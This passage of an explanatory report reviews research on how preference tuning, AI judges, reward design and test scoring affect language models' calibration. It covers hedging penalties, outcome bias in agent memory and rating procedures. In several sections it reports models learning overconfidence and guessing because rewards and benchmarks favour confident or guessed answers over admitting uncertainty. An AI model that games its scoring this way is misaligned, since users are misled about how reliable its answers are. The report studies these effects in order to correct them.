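Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose the average is 1. An answer with an original reward of 2 gets an adjusted reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer with an original reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the adjusted reward only when the original reward is above average.

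The table shows the expected calibration error of Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO, confidence requested | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
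| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Both methods had lower errors than ordinary PPO on all six sets, with similar accuracy and similar scores on two tests of general helpfulness. But the remaining errors were often large. Without written reasoning, every version answered only about one in ten GSM8K questions correctly but was still very confident.

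Ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error in nine of the 12 tests reported by Leng and colleagues, although they write that it worsened calibration. The error fell partly because the tuned model got more answers right. With written reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55% to 74%, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. A model can become both more confident and better calibrated if its accuracy rises enough.

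A model's calibration error can also fall without the model learning which of its answers are wrong. On CommonsenseQA, correct answers had higher confidence scores than wrong ones about 58% of the time, whether the model was trained with ordinary PPO or PPO-C. PPO-C seems to have reduced calibration error there mainly by lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

PPO-M did better when the researchers adapted it to direct preference optimisation and applied it to a different model, Mistral-7B. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Correct answers had higher confidence scores than wrong ones 72% of the time, up from 53%.

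PPO-M and PPO-C don't need known correct answers, which makes them easy to use but limits what they can correct, because both treat human preference as a substitute for correctness. If raters chose the 95% forecast because the bank happened to cut its rate, PPO-M would train the reward model to reward high confidence in that answer.

Another weakness of PPO-C is that its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, s. The adjusted reward is therefore highest at complete confidence when the expected reward is above average, and at zero confidence when it is below, so an honest 70% is never the best choice. This means the formula isn't a proper scoring rule, even if the underlying reward tracks the truth perfectly.

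### AI judges and hedged answers

Developers now get many of their preference labels from AI judges, which are cheaper than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five judges from 2023 and 2024. In one task, a judge was given a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer to a question was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction.

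The table gives results for correct answers written by GPT-4 in the first task and for all pairs in the second, where the incorrect response was always plain.

| AI judge | Accepts a plain correct answer | Accepts a hedged correct answer | Chooses the correct response when it is plain | Chooses it when it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
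| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

Hedges lowered accuracy in every row except one. Emphatic wording such as "I am certain" also tended to hurt an answer, but less. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in an older reward model, with plain wording first and hedges last.

The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. As a judge, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's responses over the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, that figure fell to 22.8%.

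Some of the hedges may have changed what the answers meant. The researchers drew them from phrases that language models often use, including "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "not be entirely accurate". A judge could reasonably hesitate over an answer that begins with "I don't know", so the penalty for a mild "I think" is probably smaller than the table suggests.

The nine people who did the first task judged hedged answers almost as accurately as plain ones (87.0% versus 87.3%). Like the AI judges, they had a reference answer, so GPT-4o's 19-point drop is hard to attribute to the task itself. But the result doesn't show how people rate hedged answers without a reference answer.

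The researchers tried warning the judges that such phrases might be deceptive, and separately asked them to reason before deciding. Both helped, but neither removed the problem.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) later found the same penalty when models graded job interviews. Seven models gave hedged answers lower average scores than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, averaging 2.44 for hedged answers and 3.74 for confident ones. The two smallest gaps belonged to small models, whereas in the instruction task above, larger models had tended to be less sensitive to hedges.

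The paired answers sometimes differed in more than tone, though. In one pair, the hedged candidate enjoys "breaking down complex issues", while the confident one breaks problems into smaller parts and applies efficient algorithms. The confident answer is slightly more specific, which could earn it a higher score regardless of tone.

These tests used models that are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five 2026 language models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but did not check for bias for or against hedged answers. Earlier judges were known to change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, but these newer ones hardly ever did.

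They also tested eight typed decision models, which, much like reward models, return a probability for each option without writing any text. These were more biased than the 2026 language models, and emotional tone affected them most. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Good calibration did not prevent this bias, so a judge's probabilities can be right on average while its verdicts still depend on tone.

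### Hindsight bias in language models

An AI judge that labels old forecasts may have information about how they turned out, either from the prompt or from its training data. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning*, Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated with language models an experiment on how hindsight affects people's judgements of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the effects were much larger in the models than in people. Nakayashiki also mentions a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which models' judgements about clinical cases shifted when they were given the complete timeline.

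Language models also show other human biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and found each bias in at least some of the models. Simply replacing human raters with AI judges is therefore unlikely to remove hindsight bias.

### Lessons written from chance outcomes

Nakayashiki tested whether luck can affect a model's decisions through notes it writes for itself. AI agents often record lessons from one task and read them before the next. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may record a lesson against repeating it.

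The study used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools, one with a past success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with a rate of 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools, and the researcher set the outcome to either a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.

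In Nakayashiki's experiment, a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run after seeing the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The record always favoured the better tool, even after one more failure. Nakayashiki tested 11 model endpoints (models as served by particular providers) and collected 90,084 answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for models that read an irrelevant note instead and for models that read a lesson written from a success.

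The lesson had almost no effect by itself, since models that read it after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. So the lesson seems to have worked by changing how models responded to the failure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can mean that a tool is broken. In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was clearly an error in those tasks, where it was 4.2 percentage points, but not necessarily in the others, where it was 18.1 points.

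The models also differed. With the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance". Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully.

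Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Similarly, among the Dutch doctors who judged the abdominal pain case, bad luck lowered ratings far more than good luck raised them.

The asymmetry may come from the instructions, though, an explanation that Nakayashiki suggests but did not test. ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, the writer has to consider why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes that something went wrong. After a lucky success, the record itself still contained reasons not to use the worse tool.

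Nakayashiki also added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. With this addition, models chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time after a chance failure, down from 11.6%. The rate fell from 12.5% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only from 39.1% to 33.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and it rose from 16.9% to 18.4% for Mistral Large 4.

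Another version used the same instructions after both successes and failures and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. It reduced the rate to 3.1%. But none of the failures in the study meant that a tool had become less reliable, so either change might also make models ignore failures that they should learn from.

In the study, some current models let a chance outcome outweigh a long record they were given, and telling them to disregard luck only partly helped. An AI judge that is told how a forecast turned out could make the same mistake, but the study did not test this. It tested written lessons rather than preference labels. No model compared two answers or gave a rating, and the experiment did not train a reward model.

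Plaum and colleagues' three-group design would be easier to apply to AI judges than to people. An AI judge will have no memory of its verdicts from earlier sessions, so the same judge can compare the same two forecasts in separate sessions, one for each outcome and one with no outcome given.

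## Calibration before and after preference tuning

Reward models and AI judges tend to score confident wording higher, so tuning against them could make a language model less calibrated. Most before-and-after measurements show a loss of calibration. The share of that loss that comes from raters is much harder to determine, because training methods that involve no human rater can have the same effect, and so can raters who care only about whether an answer is correct.

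### Three measures of confidence

Studies differ in what they count as a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities inside a model, the confidence it states, and behavioural signals such as hedging or refusing to answer.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in each option. Verbalised confidence is a confidence level the model writes in its answer, such as "80%". Hedges don't include a number, so researchers count them, as Zhou and colleagues did when comparing base and tuned models.

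These measures can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on option B, writes that it is 80% sure, and begins its answer with "I think". If it is right on 80% of such questions, its verbalised confidence is calibrated, but the probability it puts on its chosen option is far too high.

Users normally see only the text, so stated confidence and hedges matter most to them. But most before-and-after studies use option probabilities, because researchers can read them from any open model without relying on it to follow instructions. If tuning distorts these probabilities, the model's answers may or may not sound more confident.

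### The early evidence

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows the initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the four answer options and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

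The plots cover all of post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of human preferences. The same report warns that models trained with RLHF sometimes hedge too much on harmless requests. Post-training can therefore make a model hedge too much in prose even as the probabilities it assigns to answer options become too extreme.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found poor calibration after RLHF and largely repaired it by adjusting the temperature. Temperature is a number, T, that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 97% to option A and 1% to each of three others, a temperature of 2 changes these figures to about 77% and 8%.

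Adjusting the temperature never changes which option is most probable, so the model's accuracy stays the same. If one temperature corrects the probabilities on all questions, tuning must have exaggerated them fairly uniformly. The model still gives higher probabilities to answers that are more likely to be right.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, in tuned models, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. This suggests that tuning can damage a model's probabilities while leaving it able to describe its uncertainty fairly well.

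### Measurements since 2025

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the calibration of four open models after preference tuning. Three had gone through direct preference optimisation, and the researchers describe the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as tuned with RLHF. The two main repairs they tried were temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on separate questions, and further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target.

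The table gives the expected calibration error of each model's chosen answer on 2,000 similar questions.

| Model | After preference tuning | With temperature scaling | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. It worked less well on a different set of science questions, reducing Olmo's error only from 0.13 to 0.12, while further training reduced it to 0.02. A temperature fitted on one set of questions therefore doesn't always work as well on another.

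Repairing the models' calibration with further training didn't make their writing less appealing to an AI judge. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original models, the repaired models won between 46% and 62% of the time. A model can apparently write answers that judges like without inflated option probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were badly calibrated, so they are not a fair sample. The official tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

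In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using two sizes of each. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's.

They measured confidence in four ways. The first was to read the probabilities of the answer letters. For the other three, they asked the model in turn whether each option was correct, and recorded the probability of the word "true", a percentage that the model stated, or a level it chose on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows expected calibration error on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

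| Measure of confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Scale in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Calibration got worse on every measure, although average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The size of the decline varied greatly between models. In the chat format, the calibration error for letter probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma. In each of the three families, the larger model's calibration worsened at most about half as much as the smaller one's.

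The base models' verbalised confidence was already poorly calibrated, so tuning can't be the only cause of overconfident percentages. The errors also look large partly because the method scores all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that gives 90% to every option has an error of 0.65. Xiao and colleagues scored only the option each model chose, so their figures are not comparable with these.

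Even after tuning, stated percentages were much less calibrated here than letter probabilities, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. The method may explain this difference too, since a model rarely has to state its confidence in an option it would not have chosen.

Both of these studies used multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in open-ended answers by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

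Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, using mathematics and trivia questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including very small ones. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

One comparison separates the effects of two stages of post-training, using three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example conversations, and a version that then also went through direct preference optimisation. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated, so in this case preference tuning harmed calibration much more than imitation training did.

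Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how it answers. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many lines of reasoning, the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If that share is 60% and the answer is right nearly every time, the model is underconfident by almost 40 percentage points.

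Developers rarely publish calibration results for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey and say they may have missed isolated cases. One exception is GPT-4, for which OpenAI published calibration plots.

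### Why rewards for correct answers raise confidence

Pretraining penalises miscalibration directly. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to one of two possible answers on each of many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining will probably make such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed. This condition often fails when the model has to reason before answering, which fits the underconfidence they found in mathematics.

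Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has a 30% chance. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers A will be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, so that probability no longer matches the 70% chance that A is right.

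Preference labels can do the same even if raters always choose the correct answer. Over many such questions, raters prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, just as they preferred the 95% forecast to the 70% one, so the reward gap is again 0.85. If β, the strength of the tuning penalty, is 1, tuning raises the probability of A from 70% to 84%. If β is 0.1, tuning raises it above 99.9%.

The raters in this example don't favor a confident tone, and luck doesn't affect their choices. We should therefore expect preference tuning to cause some loss of calibration in option probabilities even with perfect raters.

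Xiao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call preference collapse. A tuned model tends to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the share of people who preferred it would justify. They propose that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They tested ways to fix the miscalibration more than they tested this explanation.

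Stated confidence and hedges are better evidence of raters' influence. A model can give answer A every time and still write that it is 70% sure, so this argument doesn't imply that its stated confidence will rise. A rise would need another explanation, such as a reward for sounding certain.

### Training without human raters

Researchers can study this effect without human raters by using verifiable-reward training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong. Training then made answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely.

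During training, the model's average confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its own text, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its confidence also became almost the same for everything it wrote.

The table compares the model before and after GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. The last column shows how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

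| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 80% |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 75% |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 61% |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 53% |

The calibration error fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, because the model got many more problems right. Ma and colleagues still conclude that training made the model more overconfident, based on a second error measure that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

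That second measure is also hard to interpret. By the formula they print, it is one part of the calibration error, so it can't exceed the total. But after training it is 0.362 and the total is 0.248, so they must have calculated at least one of the two differently.

The last column is more worrying because it shows that, after training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. A user who saw "95%" would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right, and temperature scaling couldn't restore the lost information.

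Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the reward, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on a correct line of reasoning. Spreading the probability over several correct lines would give the same reward, but any probability left on an answer that is less likely to be right lowers the expected reward. After this training, the model may be just as confident on unfamiliar problems but correct much less often.

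Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model solve the problem first and then state its confidence. The reward for a correct answer changes only how the model reasons, and a separate reward changes only how it states its confidence. The second reward is higher when the stated confidence is closer to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the eight answers that were right. If five of the eight were right and the two parts count equally, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one.

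With DCPO, accuracy was 60.8% and the calibration error for stated confidence was 0.128. Another method, which combined correctness and a calibration penalty in a single reward, had a similar error of 0.139 but an accuracy of only 56.5%. DCPO also reduced the average calibration error on three programming tests from 0.287 with GRPO to 0.175, with no loss of accuracy.

These experiments used one small model, but they show that a model's confidence in its answers can increase even when no one rewards a confident tone. A developer who removed every biased rater would still have to address this source of confidence.

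### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose between training methods, and most tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a very unsure student will score higher on average by guessing than by leaving the answer blank.

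Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 if it admits that it doesn't know the other 40. If it guesses instead, it scores 70 on average but also makes an average of 30 false statements. A developer who chooses between the two behaviors by score will therefore choose the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge grades answers from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

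They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine at 90%. At 75% the formula gives a penalty of three points, although the paper prints two, which matches a threshold of about 67%. With the three-point penalty, the model that guesses in the example above would score −20, and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60.

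Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise no single model is best, and heavier penalties for errors favor more cautious models. Stating the threshold also lets testers check whether a model declines to answer more often as it rises.

The argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they sound sure. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model can write "I'm only 25% sure, but my guess is Nouakchott" and still earn the point if the guess is correct. This grading neither penalises nor rewards an honest hedge attached to an answer. Human raters and AI judges, however, may penalise both hedges and admissions of ignorance.

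The proposed scoring also treats every answer above the threshold alike. With a threshold of 75%, someone who is 76% sure of a rate cut and someone who is 99% sure should both say only that the bank will cut. Someone who is 70% sure should decline to predict, although "70%" would be useful to a reader.

Kalai and colleagues support their case with a mathematical argument and a review of tests. They did not train models under the two kinds of scoring to compare the results. Their analysis of pretraining also explains why calibration doesn't prevent errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model can spread its probability sensibly over many possible dates and still write a false one.

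### The chat format

Part of the loss of calibration may come from the chat format. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training raised the calibration error for letter probabilities by 13.1 percentage points when the prompt stayed the same, and the chat format added another 2.7. Comparing a base model with a chatbot therefore somewhat overstates the effect of training, but the format accounts for only about a sixth of the difference.

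The researchers suspected that models are overconfident about answers presented as their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, by an average of 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for the scale in words. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

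A model that agreed with users would instead have trusted the user's answer more. The effect also appeared with mathematics problems and open-ended questions, with average differences of about 8 to 20 points.

It is reasonable for a model to be somewhat more confident in its own answers, because it would normally give only answers it rates as likely. But in the multiple-choice version, the researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including options it would never have picked. They also changed "your answer" to "the answer" when they asked for percentages, which could account for part of the difference.

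A simple suggested remedy is to present an answer as if the user had written it before asking the model how likely it is to be correct. This improved calibration but left plenty of overconfidence. Depending on the measure, the probabilities of four competing options, which should add up to 100%, added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

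Base models have no chat format, so this part of the experiment can't show where the bias came from. The model could have learned it from raters who liked assistants to stand by their answers, or from example conversations in which the assistant is nearly always right.

### Isolating the raters' contribution

To measure what raters contribute, researchers would have to train several copies of the same model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only the labels. Comparing a base model with its finished chat version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, doesn't isolate the raters' effect because nearly everything else differs too.

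The three versions of Mistral-7B come closer to isolating the effect of human labels, since the last two differ only by a round of direct preference optimisation. But that round introduced preference labels and a new training objective together, and the labels came from GPT-4, not people. *DiCal* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B after different kinds of post-training, which can show how the methods differ but not what the labels contribute. Leng and colleagues changed the rewards but left the human labels unchanged.

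None of these studies varied human labels while keeping everything else fixed. Turtel and colleagues changed only the labels when they compared real labels with randomised ones, but their real labels came from a program.

Such an experiment could use three sets of labels for the same pairs of answers. Raters would produce the first set in the usual way. Different raters would produce the second after an editor had reworded both answers in each pair to sound equally confident. The third set would be random. If the model trained on the usual labels stated more confidence than the model trained on the edited pairs, without being right more often, the likely cause would be the raters' response to tone. Training on the random labels would show how much calibration changes when the labels carry no information.

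The researchers would need to measure more than option probabilities, because better labels could make those worse. Suppose the correct answer wins 60% of comparisons when tone distracts the raters and 70% when it doesn't. If the model initially gives that answer a probability of 70% and β is 1, training on the distracted raters' labels would raise it to 78%, while training on the better labels would raise it to 84%. The better labels would therefore seem more harmful if the researchers looked only at option probabilities.

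## Collecting ratings that do not depend on luck or tone

Developers can make labels less dependent on luck and tone by changing what raters know, what they judge, and in what order. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from people judging doctors, investment managers or auditors, not AI answers.

### Hiding the outcome

The simplest way to keep the outcome from affecting a label is to collect the label before the outcome occurs. A rater who compares the two central-bank answers in February can't reward the 95% answer for coming true, and the developer doesn't have to wait until March for the label.

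It is harder to keep the outcome from raters when a question has already been resolved. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, a 2009 review by Hugh and Dekker, describes this problem in radiology. Defence lawyers may avoid telling an expert what happened to the patient, but the request itself suggests that something went wrong. One radiologist said that when films arrive from a lawyer, the only question that comes to mind is what someone missed. To recreate the original conditions, the lawyer would have to slip the films unannounced into a stack of routine ones. A pathologist recommended a similar procedure for cervical smears, but Hugh and Dekker call it "utopian" and say that Australian negligence cases almost never follow it.

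Developers are better placed than lawyers because they decide which answers raters see. They can mix resolved questions with open ones, and successes with failures. If they send out only answers that users complained about, raters will soon learn to look for faults. Raters may also remember how a well-known event turned out, so obscure questions are safer. These methods don't work for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, who have usually seen the result of the advice they are rating.

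Hiding outcomes also deprives raters of useful evidence, because some answers fail for reasons that were knowable when they were written. Suppose one in five boiler diagnoses overlooks something in the manual, and the rater can't tell which from the text. Repairs based on these diagnoses fail 80% of the time, and other repairs fail 20% of the time. A rater who learns that a repair failed should put the chance of an oversight at 50%, and one who learns that it worked should put it at 6%. A rater who doesn't know the outcome should put it at 20% in both cases.

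A developer could recover some of that evidence by using outcomes to choose which answers to investigate, but not to score them. An investigator who knows that a repair failed would look for what the diagnosis missed and note only facts that were available at the time. A rater who doesn't know the outcome would then judge the diagnosis using those facts. The investigator would also have to write notes on a random sample of successes, or raters would learn that a note means failure.

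### Showing what was known at the time

People who look back at a decision can fill gaps in the record with what they have learned since. Hugh and Dekker describe a negligence claim in which an expert assumed that a patient's neurological problem was observable when the doctor examined him, although the clinical records did not support this. A rater who knows about the March rate cut might assume that the signs were plain in February.

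Developers can give raters a file of evidence from before the answer was written. For the central-bank question, it would contain the inflation figures, the committee members' speeches and the bank's decision a year earlier. Raters could then check whether two members had called for a cut, and would rely less on how sure the answer sounds. A reference answer would be better, but an open forecast doesn't have one.

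A full file won't remove outcome bias by itself, since Baron and Hershey's participants showed it even when they had every relevant probability. But it does make the outcome less useful as evidence, so a rater has less excuse for relying on the outcome.

### Comparing answers or rating them one at a time

Showing raters two answers side by side may make outcome bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked people to evaluate someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good result, or both together. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people gave outcomes more weight when they judged the two together. Joint evaluation also increased outcome bias in another of the paper's five experiments, in which people recommended how to allocate funds to investment managers.

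Other researchers have questioned data in several papers by one of the four authors, Francesca Gino. On Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for Gino's joint papers, the other three state that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments.

Comparison can also reduce bias. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that evaluators relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes when they assessed candidates side by side. Both results could arise because comparison draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare. For job candidates that may be past performance, and for two forecasts of a resolved event it is probably which number came closer. If so, side-by-side labelling is most harmful when raters know the outcome, though raters who don't know it may compare tone instead.

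Rating answers one at a time does not eliminate outcome bias, since the large replication of the heart-surgery case used single ratings and still found a strong effect.

A scale lets raters record that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better, but this helps only if the developer trains on that information. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers, and OpenAI encouraged them to tie answers of similar quality. OpenAI then dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining rankings.

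A rating scale with a fixed top and bottom can also hide the size of a disaster. Suppose users rate the advice to back up their files a 6. Of the users who follow advice to skip the backup, nine in ten save time and rate it a 7, while one in ten lose their files and rate it a 1. The risky advice averages 6.4, so it scores higher even though it does more harm than good. Asking users how many hours they saved or lost by following the advice would record the harm better.

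### Recording a judgement first

If raters will learn the outcome anyway, the developer can ask for their judgement first. In the last experiment by Sezer and colleagues, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped participants who judged two people together overcome outcome bias. The experiment dealt with intentions, not reasoning, but a similar procedure for forecasts would have raters assess the arguments and record which answer they prefer before they see what happened.

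Recording raters' choices before they learn the outcome may help because people tend to stand by earlier ratings, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. For the same reason, the share of raters who change their minds after learning the outcome will probably understate how much it would have biased them if they had not already chosen.

Raters should still be able to correct a mistaken label. The developer could let them change a saved label if they name a fact that was available when the answer was written and that the answer overlooked or misread. For example, a rater could change a label because the answer misread the January inflation figure, but not because the bank later cut its rate.

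### Asking separate questions

When a rater simply picks the best answer, that choice combines their views on reasoning, correctness and confidence. The developer can instead ask raters separately whether the evidence supports the argument, whether the factual claims are true, and how confident the answer should have been.

Raters can answer the last question with a number. Before showing them either central-bank answer, the developer could give them the evidence and ask them to estimate the chance of a cut. If several raters average 70%, a program can calculate that one answer matches their estimate and the other exceeds it by 25 points, so no rater has to decide whether an answer sounds too sure. The ratings then depend on the raters' forecasting skill rather than their taste in tone, so this works only if their estimates are reasonably good.

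Tone can still influence raters who answer separate questions, since assertive wording misled even the workers whom Hosking and colleagues asked only to look for errors. But checking for errors first made raters' overall scores reflect those errors more closely, which is a reason to ask about facts before asking for an overall score.

InstructGPT's rating screen had separate questions for some problems, such as harmful advice and violent content, but the published picture of the screen includes none about whether an answer was too confident.

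### Warning and training raters

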